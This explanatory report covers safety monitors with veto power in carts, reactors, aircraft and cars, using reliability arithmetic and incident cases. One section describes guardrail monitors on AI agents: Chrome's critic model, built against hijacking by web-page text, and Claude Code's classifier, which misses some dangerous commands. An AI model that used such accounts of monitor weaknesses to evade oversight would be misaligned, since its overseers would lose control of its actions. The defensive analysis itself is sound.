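# How a safety monitor with a veto can itself fail: fail-safe, fail-open and fail-deadly designs

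## The controller, the monitor and the veto

The controller is the part of a machine that chooses and issues its actions. A safety monitor is a separate unit that checks those actions, or their effects, against a safety condition. It has a veto, which means it can block an action or stop the machine whatever the controller commands. In many designs, a second, simpler controller or a fixed procedure then takes over, which engineers call the fallback. Nuclear reactors, airliners, car throttles and warehouse robots have safety monitors, as do, more recently, software agents that run on language models.

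An imaginary driverless cart carries bins between the shelves and the packing tables of a warehouse. Such carts are common enough that ISO 3691-4, the safety standard for driverless industrial trucks, lists the "automated guided cart" among its examples (ISO, 2023). The cart's controller is a large program that holds a map of the building, receives orders from the stock system, plans routes around the other carts and picks a speed. The monitor is a small unit that reads a laser scanner at the front and can cut the drive, which also applies the brake, when a person is too near.

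The limit for "too near" is based on the cart's stopping distance. A cart moving at speed v, with a reaction time t and a braking deceleration a, needs a distance of v × t + v² / (2a) to stop. If the cart moves at 1.5 metres per second, the monitor takes 0.2 seconds to react, and the brake slows the cart by 1 metre per second every second, the cart travels 0.3 metres before braking starts and 1.125 metres after that, a little over 1.4 metres in all. The designer adds a margin for how far the person may move in that time. The monitor then only has to compare a measured distance with the limit, which it can do without a map, a list of orders or a route.

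Nav2, a widely used open-source navigation package for robots, includes a similar unit called the *Collision Monitor*. It takes its data straight from the sensors, bypasses the route planner, and slows or stops the robot when a collision is imminent. Its documentation compares it to a certified safety scanner, except that it runs as ordinary software on the robot's processor.

After a veto, the simplest cart stays still until the person has gone. A more capable one has a fallback, perhaps a short program that drives it slowly to the nearest parking bay. Adding a fallback is a bigger step than it sounds. *Safe-ROS* (2025) describes an independent safety system over an unverified controller in a mobile robot for nuclear inspection, and acknowledges that a hardware cut-off could do what its present safety function does. But no simple hardware guard could return the robot to a door.

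### Why engineers separate the two

If the safety check is written into the controller itself, whatever breaks the controller tends to break the check as well. Koopman (2014) argues in *Safety Critical Systems Can't Have Single Points of Failure* that a software task that performs an action incorrectly will probably also monitor that action incorrectly.

The other reason is that it is expensive to make sure that software is safe, as figures in *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) show. NASA's flight software has cost over $1,000 a line, against $10 to $50 for conventional software, and that paid for a rigorous process without any mathematical proof. Proof is more expensive still. The developers of seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 10,000 lines, wrote some 200,000 lines of proof by hand, which took 25 to 30 person-years. Nobody will do that for the whole program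 of a self-driving car, and it is doubtful that anyone could if the program includes neural networks. But if the monitor can stop every dangerous action, safety depends only on the monitor, its sensors and the brake, which computer scientists call a small trusted base. Engineers can concentrate their proofs there and tolerate faults in a complex controller.

This works because checking an answer is often much easier than finding one. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates this with sorting. Suppose a programmer has a fast sorting program that is too complicated to verify, and a slow one, Bubble Sort, that has been proved correct. The fast program can rearrange the list only through a small verified component, which prevents it from adding, deleting or altering any item. That component then makes one pass through the finished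 list to check that it is in order, while a timer guards against a program that never finishes. If the answer is late or wrong, Bubble Sort sorts the list instead. The output is always correct, however bad the fast program is, and usually arrives quickly. The fast program is the controller, the small component and the timer make up the monitor, and Bubble Sort is the fallback.

Checking a steering command is often harder than checking that a list is sorted, so Sha proposes judging the state to which the command would lead. He calls this arrangement the Simplex architecture, and Jackson and colleagues spell out its switching rule. The designer defines the safe states as those that respect the machine's operating limits and exclude outcomes such as a collision. The recovery region, R, is a smaller set within the safe states. It contains every state from which the simple controller can always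 regain control without leaving the safe states. The monitor allows a command if it would take the machine to a state in R, and otherwise hands control to the simple controller. For the cart, R contains every combination of speed and distance at which it can still stop short of the person.

The Boeing 777 is the standard example. Its normal controller uses sophisticated software written for that aircraft. Its secondary controller uses control laws from the older 747, which had been in service for more than 25 years when Sha wrote. The aircraft is supposed to stay within the envelope that the secondary controller can handle. The same approach has since been applied to neural networks. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) reports a monitor that switched from AI-based components to a simpler controller on a laboratory pendulum and on a small rover with a camera and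 a laser scanner. These results are encouraging, but two small demonstrations provide much less evidence than years of service would.

### Two protection systems at Sizewell B

A well-documented case of simplicity as a safety argument is the protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor. Littlewood and Rushby (2012) describe it in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, and one of them had helped to assess it in the early 1990s. The Primary Protection System has about 100,000 lines of software, partly because it also tests its own hardware and manages its own spare components. The Secondary Protection System is hard-wired and does not depend on software. Either system can trip the reactor, which means shutting it down and putting it in a safe state.

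Neither half runs the reactor, so in the terms used above both are monitors, and the trip is a veto that each can exercise independently. The secondary system was simple because it was designed to cover fewer faults. While both systems were still being designed, a minister told Parliament that the primary system would guard against all faults and the secondary one against "the less unlikely faults" (Hansard, 1989).

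The primary system's 100,000 lines of code made its safety hard to demonstrate. A 1991 ministerial answer, in Hansard's *Sizewell B*, records that the nuclear inspectorate would not consent to the software's use until the operator had made an acceptable safety case. At the effort per line that seL4 required, verifying the code would have taken 250 to 300 person-years, and effort probably grows faster than length. According to Littlewood and Rushby, nobody thought it plausible to claim that the software was completely correct. The primary system was required to fail on no more than one in a thousand of the occasions when it was needed. It was at least conceivable to make a much stronger claim for the hard-wired system, that it had no design faults at all.

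Littlewood and Rushby turn that difference into arithmetic. One cannot simply multiply the failure probabilities of two systems, since an occasion that defeats one is likely to be a hard occasion and so to defeat the other as well. They multiply two other quantities. Let p_A be the probability that the complex system fails on a given demand, and p_B the probability that the simple system is imperfect, which is to say that it has any fault that could ever make it fail. Given those two values,

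P(both fail on a demand) ≤ p_A × p_B.

With p_A at one in a thousand and, for illustration, p_B at one in a hundred, the bound is one in 100,000. An assessor might defend one in a hundred for a small circuit after long analysis, but the same claim would be hard to take seriously for the 100,000 lines of code. The formula covers only design faults, because Littlewood and Rushby set aside components that wear out or break, and it is only as good as the assessor's judgement of p_B. Still, it quantifies the benefit of simplicity, which most arguments for simple monitors do not.

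### The monitor-actuator pattern

Sizewell B has two monitors side by side, but the more usual arrangement pairs one controller with one monitor. *Monitor Actuator Pair Design Pattern* (Koopman, 2014) describes the version that engineers use in embedded computers. The name is misleading because the "actuator" is the controller, the chip that computes the commands, and not the motor or valve that carries them out.

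Koopman's example is an electronic throttle. One microcontroller, the controller, works out the throttle angle from the position of the accelerator pedal. A second, the monitor, reads the same inputs and the brake pedal, and checks whether the commanded angle is reasonable given the positions of both pedals. It also checks for a heartbeat, a regular signal that the controller is still processing data. If either check fails, the monitor resets the controller or closes the throttle. Koopman adds that the monitor must run on separate hardware and be able to act without relying on the controller. Having the monitor ask the controller's software to reset itself is bad practice, since this relies on the faulty software to carry out the request.

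*SafeDSE* (2026) makes the same distinction in its catalogue of such designs, which calls the controller the doer and the monitor the checker. When the checker runs on a separate processor, a random hardware fault in the doer's processor does not prevent detection. The catalogue lists no such protection for the version in which both share a processor.

Drawing on earlier work, Dantas and Nigam (2021), in *Automating Safety and Security Co-Design through Semantically-Rich Architecture Patterns*, estimate that plausibility checks can detect about 95 per cent of failures, and they recommend the pattern only for the two lower of the car industry's four grades of hazard. They also assume that the monitor has been verified, which users of the pattern must ensure for themselves.

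### A checker in front of an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tool calls, which are requests to run a command, send a message or click a button. The model is the controller, and a monitor can sit between the request and its execution. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) defines the guardrails now common on such agents as monitors that inspect a proposed action and block, rewrite or escalate it before it executes.

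Google built a monitor with a veto into the agent in its Chrome browser. In *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, Parker (2025) explains that text on a web page can hijack the model that plans the agent's actions. A second model, the User Alignment Critic, therefore reviews each action after planning and vetoes those that do not serve the user's stated goal. The critic receives only metadata about the action, not unfiltered web content, so a malicious page cannot influence it directly. After a veto, the planning model tries another plan, and after repeated failures it can return control to the user.

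The programming agent Claude Code works similarly. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a classifier checks each tool call and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the program asks a person to approve actions one at a time, so the fallback in both products is a human rather than a simple component.

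These monitors are also not simple in the way the Sizewell circuit was. The critic has a narrower task than the agent, since it only approves or refuses actions, but it is itself a model built with Gemini, and no one can prove such a model correct. The evidence for Anthropic's classifier comes from the company's own study, in which it blocked 89 per cent of a set of dangerous commands. *RATION* (2026) uses an older approach, a deterministic monitor that compares every tool call with written rules and keeps running totals of what the agent has done. It blocks any call that breaks an explicit rule. Its softer behavioural thresholds are much weaker than a veto. When the agent exceeds one, the monitor only holds the call and prompts the agent to reconsider, then raises that threshold by half.

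This problem predates language models. Jackson and colleagues argue that a self-driving car's monitor should be simple enough to verify, intervene only when it must, and protect the car across a wide range of ordinary conditions, and that a conventional monitor cannot do all three at once. In falling snow, a simple monitor either brakes for snowflakes or filters out real obstacles along with them, and one that can tell the difference needs software too complex to verify. In their design, the controller does the harder work of selecting laser readings as evidence that the road ahead is clear, and the monitor only checks that evidence. The sensor signs the readings so that the controller cannot forge them. They tested the design on a model of obstacle detection and on a race car, so how far it extends remains an open question. The warehouse cart moves slowly on flat floors with no snow, so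 it is reasonable to hope that a simple monitor will be enough.

### The objection

An engineer might object to treating the monitor as a gain, as this report has so far, because it is one more part that can break and it has power over the whole machine. A fault in the cart's route planner may send the cart down the wrong aisle, while a fault in its monitor can immobilise the cart or leave it rolling towards someone with nothing to cut the drive.

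Littlewood and Rushby count false alarms as a new risk that comes with adding a monitor. Dantas and Nigam note that an intruder may attack the monitor to stop it from working, and that a firewall, which monitors network traffic, may block legitimate messages by mistake. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives a more alarming example.

Auto GCAS, a system that takes over an aircraft's controls to keep it from hitting the ground, relies on the aircraft's navigation data. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* points out that the system's designers had to make sure a failed navigation unit could not cause it to roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground.

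A monitor has to remove more danger than it adds. Its success depends heavily on whether the rest of the machine blocks every action (fail-closed) or lets every action through (fail-open) when the monitor breaks. A monitor can miss a danger or stop a safe action. It can also stop working without anyone noticing, and then the machine keeps running unprotected while people still rely on the monitor.

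## Missed dangers and false stops

A monitor can only allow an action or stop it, so it can be wrong in two ways. It misses a danger when it doesn't stop a machine that is about to do harm, as when a person steps in front of the warehouse cart and the monitor leaves the drive running. It makes a false stop when it stops the machine although nothing is wrong, as when the cart brakes hard for a strip of plastic film hanging from a shelf. Littlewood and Rushby call these failures of omission and commission, or Type 1 and Type 2. Reactor engineers call a false stop a spurious trip. Software researchers, who treat the monitor as a detector, call missed dangers false negatives and false stops false positives.

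A monitor can make a false stop at any moment, but it can miss a danger only when one arises, which is rare. Suppose the cart's monitor checks its scanner ten times a second, or 36,000 times an hour, and almost all of these checks should lead to no action. If one check in a million wrongly triggered a stop, the cart would halt needlessly about every 28 hours. Littlewood and Rushby's formulas for reactor protection show the same asymmetry. The rate of missed dangers includes, as a factor, the rate at which dangers arise, which is small in a well-run plant, while the rate of false stops has no comparable factor to reduce it.

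Changing the monitor's limit to reduce one error also makes the other more likely. The cart needs a little over 1.4 metres to stop. If the designer sets the limit at 1.5 metres, the cart may hit someone who steps towards it. At 4 metres, it will stop whenever somebody crosses the far end of the aisle. To choose well, the designer has to know how often each error would happen and how serious it would be.

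### Two rates and two costs

Littlewood and Rushby supply the arithmetic for what they call a monitored architecture. One controller does all the work, and one monitor can raise an alarm. While the alarm is on, the rest of the system ignores the controller's output. The monitor thus turns a malfunction into a loss of function, and some larger system has to cope with the loss. At Sizewell B the question was how often two protection systems would both fail on the rare occasions when the reactor needed them. A controller works all the time, so here the calculation uses failures per hour:

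rate of missed dangers ≤ M1 + F_A × P_B1

rate of false stops ≤ M2 + F_B2 × P_B2

risk per hour ≤ c1 × (M1 + F_A × P_B1) + c2 × (M2 + F_B2 × P_B2)

The table explains the symbols and gives each a value for the cart. All the values are invented.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value for the cart |
|---|---|---|
| F_A | How often the controller does something dangerous, leaving out the failures in M1 | 0.0001 per hour |
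| P_B1 | Probability that the monitor has any fault that could ever make it miss a danger | 0.01 |
| M1 | How often a part that controller and monitor share, such as a sensor, causes a missed danger | 0.000001 per hour |
| F_B2 | How often the monitor makes false stops, if it has a fault that can cause them | 0.001 per hour |
| P_B2 | Probability that the monitor has any fault of that kind | 0.1 |
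| M2 | How often a shared part causes a false stop | 0.000001 per hour |
| c1 | Cost of a missed danger | 1,000 |
| c2 | Cost of a false stop | varies |

The costs represent the worst harm each error could cause, converted to a common scale. This harm can include injuries, lost business and damage to reputation.

Apart from the shared parts in M2, the second line contains nothing about the controller, because only the monitor can raise a false alarm. A machine without a monitor therefore has no false stops. A route planner can also halt the cart for no reason, but that isn't counted here because it can happen without a monitor. Adding a monitor reduces the risk of missed dangers but introduces the risk of false stops.

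### Why the probabilities can be multiplied

Littlewood and Rushby deal with the problem of hard cases here as they did for Sizewell B, by defining P_B1 as the chance that the monitor has any relevant fault, not the chance that it fails on a given occasion.

They argue that the cart misses a danger in a given hour only if the controller fails and the monitor does not react. A monitor that does not react must have a fault, so the probability of a missed danger is at most the probability that the controller fails in that hour and the monitor has a fault. Whether the monitor has a fault is fixed by its design and is the same in easy hours and hard ones. Once the probabilities of a controller failure and a monitor fault are known, learning that the monitor has a fault gives no information about whether the controller will fail in that hour, so the two probabilities can be multiplied to give an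 upper limit on the probability of a missed danger.

In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017) use two urns of coloured balls to explain the same reasoning for a pair of protection systems. Each ball in the first urn is a situation that the complex system could meet, and it is black if the system would get that situation wrong. Each ball in the second urn is a program that a comparable team might have written for the simple system, and it is black if the program is imperfect. The colour of the ball drawn from the first urn does not affect the draw from the second.

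The argument uses a deliberately pessimistic assumption, that an imperfect monitor misses every danger. A monitor with one obscure fault therefore gets no credit, even though it would catch 999 dangers out of a thousand. This assumption means the engineer never has to work out how the failures of the two units are related.

A monitor is "perfect" here if the critical failure never occurs, however long it runs, even if it departs from its specification in harmless ways. Littlewood and Rushby consider a probability of imperfection between one in a hundred and one in ten thousand credible for a simple, thoroughly verified program. A single relevant failure in the final tests invalidates the claim, and the engineers must then replace the monitor. Littlewood and Rushby also concede that nobody had experience assessing such probabilities, because the idea was new.

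Zhao and colleagues cite their earlier finding that if an assessor can state only part of what he believed before testing, then in the worst case even an endless run of successful tests does not raise his confidence that the program is perfect, because a program with a minute failure probability would have passed the same tests. They therefore propose a weaker claim, "quasi-perfection", which means a failure probability so small that users would probably never see a failure. In their example, a reactor protection system has to act about twice a year for fifty years. If it fails on no more than about one occasion in 10,000, there is a 99 per cent chance that it will never fail in service. Testing can support this weaker claim, though the bound gains a small extra term.

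The multiplication holds once both numbers are known, but a second difficulty is that assessors have to estimate them, and doubts about one may affect the other. An engineer who watches the controller fail in trials may start to wonder whether anybody understood the requirements, and so doubt the monitor too. Littlewood and Rushby reply that the doubts are largely separate, because the controller follows detailed software requirements while the monitor checks a simple property taken from the safety case, the structured argument that the whole system is safe enough. That is plausible when the property is well chosen, but less so when one team wrote both documents.

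The formula doesn't help with a monitor that has known faults. In Anthropic's own study, the classifier that checks Claude Code's tool calls let some dangerous commands through, so P_B1 is 1 and the first line reduces to M1 + F_A, the rate without a monitor. The classifier still does some good, but any figure for how much has to rely on its measured miss rate. That brings back the problem of hard cases, because the classifier may well misjudge the same commands as the agent.

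### The cart in numbers

Without a monitor, the cart does something dangerous at the rate F_A + M1. The shared parts belong to the controller, so their failures count with or without a monitor. The total is 0.000101 per hour, or about once every 9,900 hours. At a cost of 1,000 per dangerous action, the risk is 0.101 per hour.

With the monitor, the rate of missed dangers is at most 0.000001 + 0.0001 × 0.01, which is 0.000002 per hour, or once in 500,000 hours. The risk from missed dangers falls to 0.002, a fiftieth of what it was. The rate of false stops is at most 0.000001 + 0.001 × 0.1, or 0.000101 per hour. At that rate, the cart makes false stops about as often as it used to do something dangerous, so whether the monitor reduces the total risk depends almost entirely on how much harm a false stop does.

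If a false stop does 1 unit of harm, perhaps because a parcel leaves late, false stops add 0.0001 to the risk, for a total of about 0.002. But suppose the cart carries tall, badly balanced loads, and hard braking can throw one onto a person walking beside it. If a false stop then does 1,000 units of harm, as much as a missed danger, the total risk is 0.103, which is slightly higher than with no monitor.

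The break-even cost lies where the two risks are equal:

c1 × (M1 + F_A × P_B1) + c2 × (M2 + F_B2 × P_B2) = c1 × (M1 + F_A)

M1 appears on both sides and cancels, since the monitor does nothing about failures in the parts it shares with the controller. What remains is

c2 = c1 × F_A × (1 − P_B1) / (M2 + F_B2 × P_B2)

For the cart, this is 0.099 divided by 0.000101, or about 980. A false stop has to be almost as bad as a missed danger before the monitor does more harm than good. Because the formulas give upper bounds, the monitor might still be worth having at a ratio somewhat above 980, but nobody could show that from these figures.

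That margin is wide only while nobody has seen a false stop. Suppose the cart halts once when there is no danger, and the engineers trace the halt to the monitor's software but leave the software unchanged. The monitor is now known to be imperfect, so P_B2 rises from 0.1 to 1. The rate of false stops becomes 0.001001 per hour, and the break-even cost drops to about 99. The monitor would then not be worth using if a false stop were a tenth as costly as a missed danger.

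A monitor therefore needs a separate target for each error, and the target for false stops may well be the stricter one. Littlewood and Rushby give illustrative figures. If P_B1, the chance of imperfection that applies to missed dangers, is one in a thousand, which they call a relatively modest claim, the risk from missed dangers already falls a great deal. If false stops have serious consequences, P_B2 may have to be as low as one in a million. But one in a thousand may be enough for P_B2 as well if a long series of realistic trials without a single false stop supports a value of about 0.001 for F_B2.

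Littlewood and Rushby report that aviation guidance already lets a system reach Level A, the highest level of assurance, with a controller developed only to Level C, if the monitor meets Level A. They think their formulas could be a foundation for such rules, and add that the designer must weigh the monitor's false stops against the consequences of an unnecessary intervention.

### Flight 903

On 12 May 1997 American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300 flying from Boston to Miami, levelled off at 16,000 feet near West Palm Beach. Both pilots believed the autothrottle, which controls engine thrust, was holding the speed at 210 knots, but it was off. The speed fell to about 170 knots, and although the pilots pushed the throttles forward, the aircraft stalled. It rolled steeply to the left and right and lost more than 3,000 feet before they recovered. One passenger suffered serious injuries.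 The NTSB (1997), America's accident investigator, gave the probable cause as the crew's failure to maintain airspeed and then to recover from the stall properly.

During the upset the main flight displays disappeared. The first officer said this happened "when the situation was at its gravest". The captain said they were gone for two or three seconds, with a white diagonal line across each screen. Small standby instruments still showed attitude, speed and height.

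The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1998) explains why. Computers called symbol generator units drew the displays, and they also checked the incoming data for signs of a fault. If the roll angle, pitch angle or airspeed changed faster than a set limit, the unit assumed that the data might be unreliable, reset itself and ran a self-test for several seconds. For roll the limit was 40 degrees per second. An airliner in normal flight does not roll that fast, so such a reading would usually point to bad data, but on Flight 903 the reading was true. (Littlewood and Rushby describe the event as the reset of a data bus. The NTSB, using information from Airbus, traces it to the symbol generators.)

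In this report's terms, the monitor vetoed the display of data that it classed as unreliable. It did what its designers had specified, so Littlewood and Rushby call its action "inappropriate" rather than "incorrect". The screens would have gone blank even if P_B2 had been zero.

The timing made this false stop more harmful. In level cruise, losing the displays for three seconds would do almost no harm. But with sound data, only a violent movement of the aircraft could exceed the limit, so false stops were bound to happen when the pilots most needed their instruments. An engineer who estimated c2 from an ordinary flight would have set it far too low, which is a good reason to use the worst case. Airbus told the NTSB that nobody had reported such a reset during an upset before, so the record of past flights would not have helped much either.

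The upset had already begun when the screens went blank, and the crew recovered, but the NTSB was concerned that losing all the primary displays could critically affect a recovery. It asked the aviation regulator to make Airbus change the software so that an upset could not trigger the reset, and to have airlines warn their pilots in the meantime. Littlewood and Rushby go further and doubt that this kind of monitor was suitable at all. They think no one could have built a much better detector from the available data. They would have considered a fault-tolerant data bus instead, or checksums, which are check values sent with the data. A checksum can reveal corrupted data without assuming how fast an aircraft can roll.

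### G-VATL

The monitoring equipment on another Airbus failed in the opposite way on 8 February 2005. Barnett (2007), in *Report on the incident to Airbus A340-642, registration G-VATL*, reconstructed the flight for Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch. About eleven hours after the aircraft left Hong Kong for London, one of its four engines lost power at 38,000 feet in Dutch airspace. The pilots suspected a fuel leak. Twelve minutes later a second engine began to run down. The captain opened the valves that let the engines draw on each other's tanks, and the second engine recovered within seconds. The tanks that fed these two engines had run dry, although about 27 tonnes of fuel remained on board when the first engine stopped. The crew diverted to Amsterdam and landed safely on three engines.

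On this aircraft, two fuel computers control the movement of fuel during the flight from the centre, tail and outer wing tanks to the inner tanks that feed the engines. The one in better health acts as master. Nearly eight hours before the first engine failed, the master lost its outputs, so it could no longer command the pumps and valves or send data to the flight warning computer, which alerts the pilots. It should have handed over to the other fuel computer, but it stayed in charge, probably because the other one had calculated an even lower health level for itself. The automatic transfers stopped without any warning to the crew.

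A separate unit, the fuel data concentrator, also measured the fuel levels. It had no veto and could only signal that a tank was low. The flight warning computer accepted this signal only if both fuel computers had failed, and it disregarded the signal because its logic treated one of them as still working.

Littlewood and Rushby note that the incident report does not explain this rule, and they suggest that it was meant to prevent false alarms. The fuel computers have more sensors and can measure the fuel level more accurately, so it would make sense to ignore the cruder unit while they are working. If that guess is right, the designers reduced false alarms by making the warning depend on the computers whose failure it was supposed to reveal, which lowered F_B2 × P_B2 in the formula but raised M1.

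False alarms also did damage by making warnings routine. Barnett found that crews on this type of aircraft could expect a fuel computer fault message on about half their flights. Each fuel computer contains a command processor and a monitor processor, whose clocks drifted apart until the processors disagreed. A reset usually cleared the fault. Maintenance crews largely ignored the message, and Airbus told them to look no further if the reset worked. At the gate in Hong Kong, both of G-VATL's fuel computers failed and the pilots reset them. Another fault message appeared shortly after take-off. A reset did not clear it, and the flight continued.

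Barnett does not think the clock problem caused the loss of fuel transfer, because the loss would then have happened often on other aircraft. But a message that appears on every second flight gives pilots little reason to watch the fuel closely. The flight recorder shows that in the six hours up to 03:02, less than half an hour before the first engine failed, the crew displayed the fuel page six times, never for much more than 12 seconds. The formula counts each false alarm separately, so it leaves out the way a long run of them makes people more likely to disregard a true one. A later version of the software made the message rare.

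A month after the flight, the investigators recommended that the independent low-fuel signal always trigger the warning (Britain's CAA has reprinted the text). They later asked European and American regulators to require large aircraft to have a low-fuel warning independent of the fuel control system. European rules already required one on smaller aeroplanes and on helicopters.

Littlewood and Rushby would instead have the monitor check whether the fuel is properly distributed among the tanks. That check would have raised the alarm early in the flight, when plenty of time remained, and they expect it to give few false alarms. After a false alarm, the pilots would work through a checklist and carry on. With c2 that low, even a modest claim for P_B2 would be enough.

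### Choosing what the monitor checks

Both of these monitors followed rules that did not fit the situation, so the aircraft could get into difficulty without either monitor breaking. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that even a perfect monitor is no better than the property it checks.

A badly chosen property cannot be counted in the formula as one more imperfection in P_B1 or P_B2. Whether a program has a fault does not change from hour to hour, but how well a property matches the danger varies from one occasion to the next. A roll rate above 40 degrees per second is good evidence of bad data in cruise and poor evidence in a stall. The engineer has to estimate how often the property will fail to match the danger, and cannot assume that these mismatches are unrelated to the controller's failures.

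The cart has the same weakness. Suppose its scanner sweeps a single flat plane just above the floor. A person standing in the aisle crosses that plane, but someone leaning out over the aisle from a packing table may not. If one in twenty of the controller's dangerous failures involves someone leaning out in this way (again an invented figure), the monitor will miss 0.0001 × 0.05, or 0.000005, dangers per hour, even if its program is flawless. That is more than double the 0.000002 from everything else in the calculation. A second scanner at waist height might reduce it, but further proof of the program would not.

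This problem is harder for a driverless car, because a simple monitor usually has a less precise model of the road than the controller does. *Formal Verification of an Approach for Systematic False Positive Mitigation*, by Mehmed, Steiner and Čaušević, describes a car whose controller plans a path while its monitor uses simpler processing to work out which parts of the road are free. The monitor allows the path only if all of it lies in the free area. It may mark out too large an area around another vehicle, and so block a path that crosses the edge of that area but would pass the vehicle safely. If the car then brakes suddenly, the driver behind may run into it. A false stop can therefore do as much harm as an accident, which is the point at which the cart's monitor stopped being worthwhile.

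The designer could shrink the area around each vehicle, but the monitor would then miss more dangers. Mehmed and colleagues keep the monitor's test unchanged and send its map of the free area to the controller. The controller combines this map with its own and plans only within the area that both show as free. Any path there also lies inside the monitor's free area, so the monitor approves it. Because the controller's own map must also show the area as free, a faulty map from the monitor cannot lead a sound controller into an obstacle. The ride may be less comfortable, as in their example, where the car has to move to the far left lane because the combined map shows the other three lanes as occupied.

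They checked the logic by mathematical proof in an abstract model, assuming that no more than one of the car's three main units fails at a time. The model includes no real sensors or traffic, so it cannot show how many false stops the design would prevent on a road. The link from monitor to controller also reduces the separation between them. If a fault in the monitor fills its map with obstacles, the overlap disappears and the controller cannot plan a path.

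## What fail-safe, fail-closed, fail-open and fail-deadly mean

In the cases so far, the monitor was running, even when it was wrong. It can also stop checking altogether because it loses power, freezes or drops off the network. What the machine does then depends on how its designer connected it to the monitor. Engineers name the possible outcomes with terms that mostly start with "fail-", but different trades use the same term for different things.

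Fail-closed and fail-open describe what happens to the controller's actions. A monitor is fail-closed if its breakdown blocks them, and fail-open if its breakdown lets them through unchecked. If the monitor on the warehouse cart fails, the drive cuts out in a fail-closed design, while in a fail-open design the cart keeps moving with nothing watching the aisle.

Fail-safe and fail-deadly describe whether a part's failure leads to harm. A part is fail-safe if the whole system ends in a safe state when the part breaks, whether the system stops or keeps running. It is fail-deadly if the failure itself causes the harmful action.

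A monitor is fail-closed if it blocks actions when it breaks, and fail-safe if its failure hurts no one. Many people treat the two as the same, and for a cart or a reactor they usually coincide, because a stopped machine tends to do little damage. In an aircraft, a monitor that shuts down the only flight control computer whenever the monitor itself loses power is fail-closed but not fail-safe, because the shutdown will bring the aircraft down. An engineer therefore has to check for each property separately.

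"Open" and "closed" can mislead too. They come from doors and valves, where "open" means that something can pass. But an open switch in an electrical circuit stops the current, so a relay that "fails open" may be what makes a monitor fail-closed.

### The electric door lock

An electric lock on an office door is a small monitor that checks a card and blocks anyone without one. In the lock trade, a fail-safe lock unlocks when it loses power, and a fail-secure lock stays locked (US National Institutes of Health, *Fail Safe vs. Fail Secure Electronic Locksets*, 2020).

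Calling a lock "fail-safe" is meaningful only if the harm it should prevent is specified. A lock that opens when the power fails lets people get through the door in a fire, but it also lets in a thief who cuts the power. Construction Specifier's *Fail safe vs. fail secure* raises this objection, questioning whether a building should stand open every time the electricity fails.

Most doors with fail-secure locks still let people leave during a power cut, unlike the one in the textbook example, which traps people in a burning building. iDigHardware's *FAQs about Fail Safe and Fail Secure* (2022) explains that "fail-safe" and "fail-secure" usually describe only the outside of the door. The inside handle works mechanically, so it needs no power. Fail-secure locks are much more common on such doors because they keep strangers out during a power cut without trapping anyone inside.

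The conflict is real for hardware that can hold people in, such as an electromagnetic lock, and building codes typically require that hardware to release on a fire alarm, a power failure or both. It is also real in stairwells, where someone who has fled a floor may find smoke and need to get back onto one of the floors. According to iDigHardware's *Fail Safe vs Fail Secure* (2012, since updated), the 2024 edition of the International Building Code requires fail-safe locks on stairwell doors to release on a fire alarm, a power failure or a signal from emergency staff.

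Most stairwell doors are also fire doors, which must stay latched to hold back a fire. An electric strike is the part of the door frame that holds the latch. A strike sold as "fail-safe" releases the latch when the power fails, so it would be dangerous on these doors in a fire. iDigHardware therefore warns that strikes on fire doors must be fail-secure. Builders can fit stairwell doors with a fail-safe lock instead, which frees the handle when the power fails but keeps the door latched.

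At NIH, doors to animal research and biocontainment laboratories must be fail-secure while still letting people out.

A firewall raises the same difficulty. If it passes all traffic when it crashes, the staff can keep working, but an intruder can get in. If it blocks all traffic, it keeps intruders out but also cuts off legitimate users. Losing that traffic may not matter to a shop at night, but it matters a great deal to a hospital that sends patient alarms over the same network.

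### Safety and liveness

Computer scientists can name the harm more exactly by using a distinction from Lamport's *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (1977) between two kinds of property one might prove about a program. A safety property means that something will not happen, and a liveness property means that something must happen. In the paper's main example, one process puts messages into a buffer of limited size and another takes them out. The safety property is that no process ever adds to a full buffer or takes from an empty one. A program that never moves a message also has that property, so safety alone is not enough.

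*Fundamentals of Fault-Tolerant Distributed Computing in Asynchronous Environments* (Gärtner, 1999) illustrates safety and liveness with traffic lights at a junction. Safety requires that no two lights show green at once. Liveness requires that every waiting car eventually gets a green light and crosses. If all the lights stick on red, the junction still satisfies safety but not liveness.

*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gave the distinction its standard mathematical form. It treats a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states, and if the program stops, its last state repeats forever. A property P is the set of runs that satisfy it. Here α is a finite beginning of a run, β is an infinite continuation, and αβ is the two joined together.

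P is a safety property if every run outside P has some beginning α such that αβ is outside P for every β.

P is a liveness property if for every α there is some β such that αβ is in P.

In the warehouse, "the cart never hits anyone" is a safety property, because if the cart hits someone at step 500, nothing later in the run can undo it. "The cart eventually delivers the bin" is a liveness property, because a cart that has not delivered its bin by step 500 may still deliver it later.

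Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property combines a safety property and a liveness property. For any property P, let Q be the set of runs whose every beginning could still be continued into P, and let L be the set of runs that are either in P or outside Q. Q is a safety property that contains P. L also contains P, and any run in both Q and L must be in P, so the runs in both are exactly those in P. L is a liveness property because every beginning can be continued into L. If a beginning can be continued into P, that continuation is in L, and if it can't, all its continuations are outside Q and therefore in L. "Deliver the bin without hitting anyone" splits in this way into the two requirements above.

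A monitor with a veto can prevent a collision by blocking an action at the right moment, but it cannot get a bin delivered by blocking actions.

Adding a deadline can turn a liveness property into a safety property. "The bin arrives eventually" is a liveness property, but "the bin arrives within ten minutes" is a safety property, because a missed deadline can't be put right later. Many requirements that sound like getting work done are formally safety properties for this reason, such as the requirement that a cooling pump start within a minute. A machine can violate them by stopping. The mathematics also relies on the assumption that a stopped program stays in its last state, which is reasonable for a computer but false for an aircraft at 38,000 feet. A machine may therefore have to keep working to satisfy a safety property.

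### What survives a fault

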